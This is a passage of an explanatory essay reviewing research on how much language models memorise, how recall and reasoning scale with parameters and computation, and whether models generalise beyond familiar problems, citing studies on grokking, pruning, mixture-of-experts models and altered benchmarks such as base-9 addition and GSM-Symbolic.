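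In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found that their models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets, counting all the parameters. This is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. They also found that the number of facts a model can store grows exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. This is compatible with capacity being proportional to size, because their models had a table with a separate row of parameters for every person or thing in the data, and the table grew along with the facts. At the largest size, 49,920 facts, the table contained 99 percent of the parameters. The other 4,617 could not have held the facts alone, because each would have had to store about 150 bits.

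They also tested facts that follow rules, such as "if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling". A model that uses the rule has less to store, and carefully tuned models needed less width for these facts than for random ones. Less carefully tuned models needed as much width as for random facts, so having a rule in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) applies the idea of capacity to full-sized models, estimating their size from their recall of obscure facts. Li asked up to 1,400 questions of 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). This is compatible with capacity being proportional to size, because obscure facts vastly outnumber famous ones, so each step towards obscurity takes far more storage. Newer models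 did not answer a significantly larger share correctly than older models of the same size.

The estimates have an error band of about threefold in either direction. Li also dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which probably makes the trend look tidier than it is.

### What an 8-billion-parameter model can hold

Morris and colleagues give the example of a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is

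8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

That is about one bit for every 520 tokens. Even if the text could be compressed to one bit per token, a verbatim copy would need about 520 times the model's capacity. The theoretical maximum of 16 bits per parameter would still allow less than 0.01 bits per token, so the model cannot be even a compressed copy of its training corpus.

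A model can still contain copies of some passages because it doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly across its training data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a 6-billion-parameter model could reproduce at least 1 percent of the Pile, or about 8 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model can store only 2.7 gigabytes. Both figures can be right, because text compresses well and a model needs to store a repeated passage only once.

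A capacity of 28.8 billion bits also leaves plenty of room for learned routines. A 10-kilobyte program takes up 80,000 bits, so 360,000 such programs would fit, though a network may need more or less space for a routine than a program file does. Chollet describes language models as stores of reusable templates, not of documents, so the calculation is consistent with his account.

### Double descent

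The limit on storage also affects how well a model generalises. Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large sets of ordinary web text. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model unable to store every passage separately has to share information between passages, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

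This rise and fall is an example of double descent. Researchers more often show it by keeping the data fixed and enlarging the model:

1. A very small model misses most of the patterns in the data. As it grows, it captures more of them, and its error on new cases falls.
2. Near the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, the error rises. Few settings of the parameters fit all the examples, including the mistaken ones, and those settings may give wild answers in between.
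3. Beyond that size, many settings fit the examples. Training tends to find a simpler one, and the error falls again.

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak in test error where the model can barely fit its training data, which is why adding data can make a model worse. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), larger models past the peak can be more compressible than smaller ones. The same paper notes that researchers described double descent some three decades before it became famous, and that simple linear models also show it. Double descent is therefore not a sign that a large network has begun to understand anything.

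The two experiments approach the peak from opposite sides. When researchers enlarge the model, it generalises better once it has much more capacity than it needs to memorise the data. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, the model generalises better once the data exceed its capacity. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the data far exceed that capacity. When trained on enough text without duplicates, the models that Morris and colleagues tested reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen.

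However, this measure also counts widely known facts as generalisation. For example, Canberra being Australia's capital counts as a general pattern, because so many documents mention it that the reference model would predict it too. A model could score well on this kind of generalisation just by storing such facts.

### Grokking

A small network can also start generalising long after it has memorised its training examples, a delay known as grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on division in clock arithmetic with 97 numbers. They gave it half of the 9,312 possible equations and kept the rest for testing. The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of generalising before step 100,000. It took close to a million steps to get nearly all the test equations right.

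A common explanation is that the network learns two solutions at different speeds. It quickly memorises the answers, which brings the training loss close to zero. A general procedure takes longer to learn, but it can produce the same answers with smaller weights, which training often favours. The procedure therefore keeps strengthening while the memorised answers still determine the output. Accuracy on the test equations jumps when the procedure starts to determine the output instead.

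Weight decay, a technique that steadily shrinks the weights, supports this explanation. Power and colleagues found that a network trained with it needed less than half as much data to generalise as one trained with most other techniques. But their million-step example used no weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole cause. A lack of space can't be either, because the training answers contain about 31,000 bits and the network could hold ten times as much even at Song and Ye's low figure.

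Song and Ye treat grokking as a race between memorisation and generalisation. They measured how long networks of different sizes took to generalise in clock arithmetic, and how long they took to memorise an equal amount of random information. The smallest networks neither memorised nor generalised. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had enough room to memorise all the training answers. In still larger ones, memorisation usually came first and generalisation later. A model can therefore generalise without running out of space, though running out may push it to do so, as Morris and colleagues suggest.

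As the networks grew, memorisation sped up more than generalisation did. This result concerns how fast a network learns one kind of arithmetic during training. It doesn't show whether a larger language model is better at picking up a new task afterwards, so it isn't direct evidence for the weak claim, despite the similarity.

### Do large language models grok?

These effects only partly carry over to large language models. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models scale, probably because standard training methods suppress it. Grokking has mostly appeared on small mathematical datasets, and it becomes less extreme as the data grow. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, but Jeffares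 and van der Schaar note that this required starting the networks with unusually large weights. Pretraining also uses most of its text about once, whereas the classic experiments trained on the same data thousands of times.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) nevertheless reports a local form of grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The loss on particular groups of training passages levelled off before performance on related test questions improved, and the delay was longer for harder material. They found no single moment when the whole model began to generalise.

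This study is weaker evidence than the clock-arithmetic experiments. It counted a passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stable, which can happen before the model has seen the passage if it resembles earlier text. It also grouped test questions by the point after which the model consistently answered them correctly, so the grouping itself partly produced the jump in each group's accuracy. The results suggest that abilities keep developing after the loss on related text has stopped falling, but not that the model first memorised its data and then discovered the rules.

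### Separating the weights that memorise

If memorised passages and general skills depend on different weights, researchers should be able to remove one and keep much of the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this with OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They distinguished the two by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends when the weights change slightly in a particular direction. Directions that matter for one memorised passage are sharply curved for that passage but hardly affect others, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over a large body of text, while directions that many texts share remain curved.

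Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens, then removed the flattest directions from parts of three of the model's layers. The damage varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Share of original score remaining |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
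| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edited model lost the most accuracy on rare facts. Its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent, while its accuracy at naming countries' largest cities hardly changed. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original model but gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220 instead of 260.

Arithmetic may have suffered because the model had memorised many sums, or because exact calculation relies on specialised weights that other tasks seldom use. The method therefore separates widely shared weights from narrowly used ones, which is not quite the same as separating reasoning from memorisation. It also made the model somewhat worse overall, raising its perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Still, recall and reasoning seem to depend on partly different weights, so one could in principle improve faster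 than the other as models get larger.

The amount a language model can memorise grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. This supports the claim that scaling adds knowledge, since a larger model has room for more of it. But measuring storage can't show whether a larger model needs fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task, so whether scaling also adds the ability to adapt remains open.

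## Do larger models gain more in factual recall than in reasoning?

Enlarging a model may improve both recall and reasoning, so the weak claim depends on which improves faster. Researchers have compared the two by shrinking models and by increasing either parameters or computation alone. Most of these experiments found that recall depends more on the number of parameters than reasoning does. Several also found that reasoning improves as ordinary models grow, which fits the weak claim but not the strong one.

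### Removing weights from a trained model

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. They pruned six models with 12 to 33 billion parameters, setting more and more of the weights to zero. Their main method worked through each model layer by layer, removed the weights that affected the layer's output least, and adjusted the others to compensate. They did not retrain the models afterwards.

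They then gave the pruned models tasks that relied less and less on memory. In closed-book tests, the model had to answer trivia questions from memory. In open-book tests, the prompt included a passage containing the answer. In "overriding" tests, the passage gave a made-up answer, and the model had to follow the passage rather than its memory. Finally, the model saw 32 lists of four whole numbers, each with a label, and had to work out the label of a new list. Each of the 2,048 trials used a newly generated rule for assigning labels, so the model could not have memorised it.

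The table shows how many weights Jin and colleagues could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original value.

| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Answering with the right passage in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts the facts | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule or a small neural network from examples | 60% |
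| Learning a decision tree from examples | 70% |

A second pruning method and a third family of models gave the same order with smaller gaps. With the second method, the limits were 30 percent for closed-book trivia, 40 percent for open-book trivia and 50 percent for the linear rule.

The 5 percent threshold makes the labelling tasks look more robust to pruning than they are. The linear rule has only two labels, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. A model that falls from 70 percent to 66.5 has lost 5 percent of its accuracy but 17.5 percent of its lead over guessing. Guessing hardly ever answers a trivia question, so on those questions the two losses are about the same. The high guessing rate may explain why the models tolerated *more* pruning, up to 80 percent, when Jin and colleagues made the linear task harder by using lists of eight numbers. At that point the 33-billion-parameter model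 was badly damaged, with its perplexity on ordinary text up from 5.9 to 36.1. The intact models were probably already so close to guessing that they had little accuracy to lose. The open-book and overriding results, which don't have this problem, still show a clear difference from recall.

Pruning also differs from training a smaller model, because a pruned model was large while it was learning. The experiment therefore shows how many weights a model needs to keep an ability, which may be fewer than it needed to acquire it. Jin and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing separately trained OPT models, which had all seen the same amount of text. Closed-book accuracy was more than 5 percent lower with 13 billion parameters than with 30 billion. On open-book questions, a model with 6.7 billion parameters stayed within 5 percent of the largest one, and learning from examples held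 up similarly well.

Jin and colleagues suggest that a model needs space for each fact, whereas one small mechanism for learning from examples could serve every task. They also found that recall relied more on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than on the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Learning from examples relied on both types of layer about equally.

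### Pruning reasoning models

The models in that experiment did not write out any reasoning. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made this model by distillation, which here meant training it on the output of the much larger R1.

Zhang and colleagues pruned increasing shares of the model's weights to find when its score fell by more than half. On questions that required combining several remembered facts, this happened when between 30 and 40 percent of the weights were removed. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, it happened between 40 and 50 percent. On easier tests of logic and of reasoning about time, it happened between 60 and 70 percent.

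Recall again failed first, but hard mathematics failed soon after. With 60 percent of its weights removed, the model solved none of the AIME problems. The large gap that Jin and colleagues found may be due in large part to their simple in-context tasks, since copying an answer out of a passage takes little model capacity. But the new evidence is thin, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and Zhang and colleagues ran this test once. Questions that combine several facts also need some reasoning, so the recall score could have fallen because either recall or reasoning got worse.

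### Is it better to add parameters or data?

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, asked which size of model makes the best use of a fixed amount of training computation. Suppose a developer can afford 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the number of parameters times the number of tokens has to equal 10¹⁸. The developer could choose any of these:

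- 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens
- 200 million parameters and 5 billion tokens
- 400 million parameters and 2.5 billion tokens

Suppose the middle-sized model has the lowest loss on general text, while the largest does best on trivia and the smallest does best on code. Roberts and colleagues would call trivia "capacity-hungry", because performance on it improves with more parameters even when that means halving the training data. They would call code "data-hungry".

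The study found this pattern in models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters, using nine compute budgets and 19 sets of test questions. It used code to represent reasoning because people disagree about what else should count as reasoning.

The difference might have come from the training text, which was 58 percent fact-rich text and only 20 percent code. When the researchers added more code, code tasks benefited more from model size, so the mixture did matter. But knowledge tasks still benefited more than code tasks when the researchers compared mixes with equal shares of each, such as one with 40 percent code and another with 40 percent factual text. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code. They had enough compute to run this check only at the smallest of their nine compute budgets, so the study does not show whether the difference persists in large models after correcting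 for the mixture.

Roberts and colleagues showed that knowledge and code benefit most from different ways of scaling up, but not that scaling improves one more than the other. Scale includes training data as well as parameters, so a skill that benefits more from extra data than from extra parameters still improves with scale.

### Adding parameters without computation

An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token, so adding parameters also adds computation. A mixture-of-experts model can add parameters without adding as much computation. It replaces each feed-forward layer with many versions of that layer, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. A model with 64 experts that uses two at a time has far more total parameters than active ones.

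Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, used this design to test memory and reasoning separately. For memory, they trained models on invented phone books and measured the largest one each model could recite with at least 90 percent accuracy. That size depended on total parameters. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. For reasoning, they trained models to find the shortest route between two points in networks of 50 points, then tested them on new networks. Extra experts helped little on this task, while making a dense model wider consistently improved it.

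They also gave a reason for the difference, which they proved for a simplified, one-layer case. The model has to determine whether a two-step route joins two points in a network. Before any expert can work on the problem, the model must compress its information about the network into the fixed-length list of numbers that represents a token. If that list is too short, the model loses information that no number of experts can restore. A somewhat wider dense model can solve the problem.

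The same division appeared in models trained on 65 billion tokens of real text. Scores on factual questions rose with total parameter count. In mathematics and common-sense reasoning, dense models did better than mixture-of-experts models with the same total parameter count.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that as they added experts, trivia scores kept rising, but performance on school mathematics problems improved and then got worse, even though training loss was still falling. Neither reinforcement learning nor more test-time compute removed this difference. Among models with the same loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better, so the rule that equal loss brings equal ability seems to fail for mixture-of-experts models.

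The decline in reasoning probably has more to do with too little data than with models being too large. Nakamura and colleagues trained every model on 125 billion tokens, and reasoning was best at about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters. Reasoning might not decline at that point if the training data grew with the model.

These results matter for interpreting newer systems because many leading models are now mixtures of experts. Two models with the same total number of parameters may do very different amounts of computation, and a larger total mostly means more room for facts.

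### Adding computation without parameters

The opposite experiment is to run the same layers more than once, which makes the calculation longer without adding weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, tried this on small models. To measure reasoning, they generated arithmetic word problems in which each quantity depended on others, and tested the models on new problems that took 15 steps. Running a four-layer model's layers twice raised its accuracy from 46 to 62 percent. To measure knowledge, they had other models memorise random numbers. Repeating the layers barely changed how much these models could store.

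Ordinary models in the same study also reasoned better when they had more layers. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning can improve without extra parameters, but it does not establish how much they help.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) similarly reports that, on simple reasoning tasks, a model that repeated its layers did about as well as one of the same depth with several times as many parameters. When trained on ordinary text, the repeating model was worse at prediction and memorisation, but repetition helped its reasoning more than its recall. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites separate evidence that repetition does not raise the storage limit of about two bits per parameter.

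The largest test here is *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion parameters that runs its layers four times. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Ouro scored 71.0, the same as Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, which has nearly three times as many parameters. Ouro scored 82 to Qwen3's 60 on a set of competition mathematics problems, but 67 to Qwen3's 73 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that relies more on knowledge.

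Running Ouro's 1.4 billion parameters four times takes roughly as much computation per token as running 5.6 billion once. The two models also had different training data, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But the experiments with mixture-of-experts models and with repeated layers also suggest that factual recall depends mainly on how many parameters a model has, while reasoning depends more on how much computation it does with them. In a dense model, adding parameters also adds computation, so enlarging the model can improve its reasoning even if the extra parameters themselves aren't the reason.

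### Quick answers and second thoughts

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, separated recall from reasoning by asking 15 models to answer exam questions immediately, then to reason step by step and revise their answers. They treated the accuracy of the immediate answers as knowledge and the improvement after reasoning as reasoning ability. The table gives their MMLU results for Meta's LLaMA models.

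| Parameters | Quick answers correct | Correct after reasoning | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 35.1% | 35.1% | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| 3 billion | 52.4% | 55.9% | 35.9% | 25.9% |
| 8 billion | 60.3% | 65.7% | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| 70 billion | 81.1% | 82.4% | 38.1% | 7.2% |

Quick answers kept improving as models grew, but the benefit of reasoning peaked at 8 billion parameters. Up to that size, the benefit grew mostly because reasoning changed fewer correct quick answers to wrong ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models become much more prudent but only a little more intelligent.

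The measure itself causes some of this flattening. The 70-billion-parameter model got 19 percent of its quick answers wrong, compared with 40 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, so it had about half as many mistakes to correct, and those were probably harder. If a larger model corrects the same share of harder mistakes, its reasoning has improved, but this measure would show no change. Quick answers are also not pure recall. A model that immediately answers a mathematics question correctly may have worked it out internally, and Yang and colleagues would count that as knowledge.

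Their data also show that factors other than size matter. Alibaba's Qwen 32B and QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, have the same number of parameters, but QwQ corrected 55 percent of its wrong answers, while Qwen corrected only 34 percent.

### Where reasoning improves with size

Some comparisons go against the weak claim. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* includes scores for Qwen3 base models, all trained on 36 trillion tokens, and reasoning scores rose more than knowledge scores from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. The score on MMLU, the knowledge benchmark in this comparison, rose from 62 to 77. The reasoning scores rose from 54 to 78 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 26 to 62 on competition mathematics.

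This doesn't refute the weak claim either. MMLU questions often need reasoning as well as facts, and they tend to cover well-known material, which even a small model can store. The mathematics scores may also exaggerate the gain in reasoning, because they give no partial credit. A test of obscure trivia might have shown a much larger gain in knowledge, so the choice of test can apparently determine which ability seems to grow faster.

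Experiments on tiny networks avoid some of these problems because researchers control everything the network has seen. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) taught networks a set of invented relations and tested two kinds of inference. One was composition, such as working out that if Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, then Ann is Carl's grandmother. The other was analogy, which meant matching each member of one group with the member that played the same role in another.

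Composition improved consistently as the networks grew, but analogy did not. The narrowest networks almost never learned analogy, medium ones often did, and the widest had more difficulty than the medium ones. Minegishi and colleagues warn that the poor results of deeper networks may reflect unsuitable training settings, and the same could be true of the widest. *Reason to Rote* (2025) likewise found that two-step inference needed a larger network than a simpler task did, although wider networks were also better at memorising.

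Reasoning may suffer badly below a minimum model size. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) examined how best to use limited memory in a reasoning model. Extra weights helped more than longer answers up to about 4 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, and longer answers helped more above that size. This fits the flattening that Yang and colleagues saw, but it also means that very small models cannot make up for their size just by producing longer answers.

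### Small models that reason well and know little

If reasoning needs fewer parameters than recall does, developers should be able to build small models that are good at one and bad at the other. They have. Zhang and colleagues compared R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with smaller models distilled from it:

| Parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Logic | Combining facts from memory |
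|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 46.7 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| 32 billion | 64.4 | 82.3 | 2.7 |
| 70 billion | 65.6 | 79.8 | 13.3 |
| 671 billion | 73.3 | 76.4 | 17.0 |

The smallest model matched R1 on logic and scored almost two-thirds as high in mathematics, but none of its answers to the factual questions was exactly right. In separate tests reported with Ouro, the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B scored 73.0 on the same mathematics competition, about the same as R1, which has roughly 84 times as many parameters.

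These models date from 2025, and each distilled model learned from R1's worked solutions. The small models show that a few billion parameters can hold considerable reasoning skill, but not that developers could have produced that skill without first training a large model. Developers also chose to distil reasoning rather than trivia, which explains part of the contrast.

Although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found no significant gain in recall between older and newer models of the same size, reasoning at a given size has often improved. Qwen3 1.7B scored only 1.5 points more on MMLU than the slightly smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, but about 10 more on BIG-Bench Hard and on school mathematics. The gains were less even between the larger models, with Qwen3 8B far ahead of Qwen2.5 7B on BIG-Bench Hard but barely ahead in mathematics. Qwen3 was trained on twice as much text, which fits the finding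 that reasoning benefits particularly from more training data.

### Basic knowledge of the physical world

Tests with pictures and videos complicate the division between knowledge and reasoning. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 230 models that accept both images and text on 12 abilities that people develop in childhood. These range from basic abilities, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists, through judging what another person can see, to the most advanced, such as working out how a mechanism moves. People did consistently well on all of them, but the models did worse on the basic abilities than on the advanced ones. Increasing model size also improved the basic abilities less than the advanced ones, or not at all.

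When Li and colleagues altered images so that the right answer changed but the familiar cues remained, larger models still tended to follow the cues. This counts against the idea that general understanding comes with size. But the abilities that did improve with size included advanced reasoning, so the results don't fit a simple contrast between facts and reasoning. The basic abilities are closer to what Chollet calls innate knowledge. They also depend on vision, so a larger language component might not help a model that cannot detect the relevant detail.

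Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, show how a rising score on such tests can mislead. They showed 112 models frames from paired videos in which, for example, someone poured a liquid into a glass of a different shape, and asked whether the amount had changed. In one video of each pair the amount stayed the same, and in the other it changed. The best model answered 69 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 98 percent for people and 33 percent for guessing. Models that did better when the amount stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed, which suggests that many favoured the answer "the same". Eighty-two of the models got both videos in a pair right less than 10 percent of the time.

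### How much of this measures adaptation?

In these studies, "reasoning" can mean writing code, finding routes, solving word problems or revising an exam answer. Most of these are skills the models had been trained on. Jelassi and colleagues trained their networks on a million route-finding examples, and Zhu and colleagues used 500,000 word problems of the same kind as those in the test. The test problems were new, but the models had already learned the procedure for solving them, which counts as stored knowledge. These experiments therefore compare storing individual facts with storing general procedures, and show that procedures usually take less capacity to store.

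Of the tasks discussed here, only Jin and colleagues' labelling tasks required a model to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. On those tasks, separately trained models a fraction of the size did nearly as well as the larger ones. This is the closest thing to evidence in this section that scale adds little ability to adapt. But the result comes from one family of models with at most 30 billion parameters, tested on short lists of small whole numbers, and other studies have found that in-context learning improves with model size.

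## Do models solve only problems that resemble their training data?

Most of the reasoning tests in the previous section used new problems of a kind that the models had been trained on. To find out whether a model can solve less familiar problems, researchers take a task it does well and change a detail that should make little difference, such as the names, numbers or conventions. Accuracy should fall only slightly if the model has learned the procedure, but a lot if it depends on having seen very similar problems.

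Models from 2023 and 2024 were often much less accurate on such tests, which supported Chollet's description of them as stores of templates. In 2026, however, models proved mathematical conjectures that people had tried to prove for decades.

### Adding in base 9

In base 10, the everyday system, 47 means four tens and seven ones. In base 9 it means four nines and seven ones, and there is no digit 9. Adding 47 and 38 in base 9 starts with the right-hand digits. Seven and eight make fifteen, which is one nine and six ones, so the right-hand digit of the answer is 6 and the 1 is carried. The left-hand digits then give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 86. In base 10 the answer is 85. The method is the same, except that carrying starts at nine instead of ten.

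Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums like this in each base. OpenAI's GPT-4, told to think step by step, got 98 percent right in base 10 but only 39 percent in base 9. An early version of Anthropic's Claude fell from 99 percent to 1 percent.

A model could also fail because it misunderstood the instructions. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked the models which number comes after a given number in base 9. A model that understands base 9 should know that 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 got 90 percent of these questions right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its failure.

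They altered ten other tasks in similar ways. The table shows some of GPT-4's scores when it was told to think step by step.

| Task | Alteration | Usual score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
| Predicting a program's output | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |
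| Giving objects' positions on a map | Compass directions swapped, rotated or scrambled | 98% | 9–71% |
| Writing code that draws an object | Object upside down or on its side | 86% | 47–52% |
| Finding guitar chords | Strings tuned differently | 43% | 10–26% |

These results suggest that GPT-4 had not learned fully general procedures, but they don't show that it had only memorised answers. A model that could add only in base 10 would get almost no base-9 sums right, and GPT-4 got more than a third right. Models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together.

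On longer sums, with four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 83 percent in base 10 and 15 percent in base 9. Its accuracy on new two-digit sums in base 9 rose a great deal, to 88 percent, after it saw 16 worked examples. GPT-4 may have learned the method from the examples, or they may have prompted it to use a method it had met in training, since base 9 is unusual but not unknown.

The altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. Sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average, and a musician asked for a tune in an unfamiliar key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert each note. Wu and colleagues hypothesized, but did not show, that people would manage the altered tasks if they had enough time.

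The experiment also does not isolate the effect of scale, because the developers had not disclosed the size or training of any of the four models. Wu and colleagues do cite separate evidence that larger models sometimes do worse when a task contradicts their training data, because they rely more on that data.

### New school mathematics problems

A less drastic test keeps the rules and replaces the problems. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that developers long used to compare models. Because it is public, copies of its questions and answers may have ended up in training data. (The same concern applies to the ARC puzzles.)

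Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of the GSM8K benchmark, without help from any language model. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K. Other people who tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five succeeded 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Under a time limit, people also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so the new set was no harder.

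Some models scored up to 8 percent lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original test tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

However, the strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no gap. Even the models with large gaps solved many new problems. Phi-2, a small model that lost 6 percent, got more than half of the new problems right.

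The strong models' results have two obvious explanations. The models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen the originals, or their developers may have been more careful to keep the test out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

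This suggests that more capable models depend less on memorised answers, but the test is less sensitive to memorisation in strong models. Memorising an answer raises a score only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. A model that can solve 95 percent of such problems unaided would gain only five percentage points by memorising the entire test.

### Changing the details of a problem

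A model can solve a new problem of a familiar type by reusing a familiar method. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) therefore tested which changes make problems harder for models. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant detail that sounded relevant.

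In one of the problems with an irrelevant detail, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 25 models. The Gemma models are versions that Google tuned to follow instructions.

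| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | An irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 46 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92 | 88 | 63 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that models were matching problems to solutions seen in training rather than reasoning formally. The first two columns only weakly support this. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85 percent has a margin of error of about seven points either way, and most of the drops were smaller than that. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the difference would not be significant under one group of critics' statistical assumptions. Most models scored lower on the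 variants, but since they all answered the same 100 questions, slightly easier originals could explain this.

The drop with extra conditions is far too large to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. A model that makes occasional slips will make more of them on a longer problem. Accuracy fell faster and faster as conditions were added, which slips alone would not normally cause. But a single extra condition can add more than one step, so slips could still explain the pattern.

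The irrelevant details are better evidence of template use. School problems rarely contain numbers that the solver should ignore, so a model can learn that every number needs an operation. Worked examples often failed to correct this. In one experiment, several models still used the irrelevant detail even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without it. Some weaker models improved considerably, though.

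Larger Gemma models coped much better with longer problems but, relative to their baseline accuracy, no better with misleading ones. The baseline was each model's accuracy on problems with new names and numbers. When the problems had two extra conditions, the 2-billion-parameter model kept only 11 percent of that accuracy, while the 27-billion-parameter model kept 72 percent. When the problems had an irrelevant detail, the smallest model kept 39 percent, the middle one 28 percent and the largest 34 percent.

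Microsoft's Phi-3 models fit this pattern less well. When problems included an irrelevant detail, the smallest model kept 22 percent of its accuracy and the largest kept 36 percent. Neither comparison isolates the effect of scale, because the models had also received further training after pretraining.

### Have the gaps closed?

None of these three studies tested a model released after 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even within the studies, the gaps were smaller for newer models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base 10, but in base 9 GPT-3.5 got 10 percent right and GPT-4 got 39 percent. The reasoning model o1-preview lost almost no accuracy when problems became longer, and lost less than GPT-4o when problems included irrelevant details.

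A model that can prove new theorems can probably add in base 9, but it may not do so reliably when the wording is misleading. In 2024, o1-preview could solve nearly all of the longer problems and still fail because of an irrelevant remark about inflation. We therefore can't tell from the older scores whether the gaps have closed.

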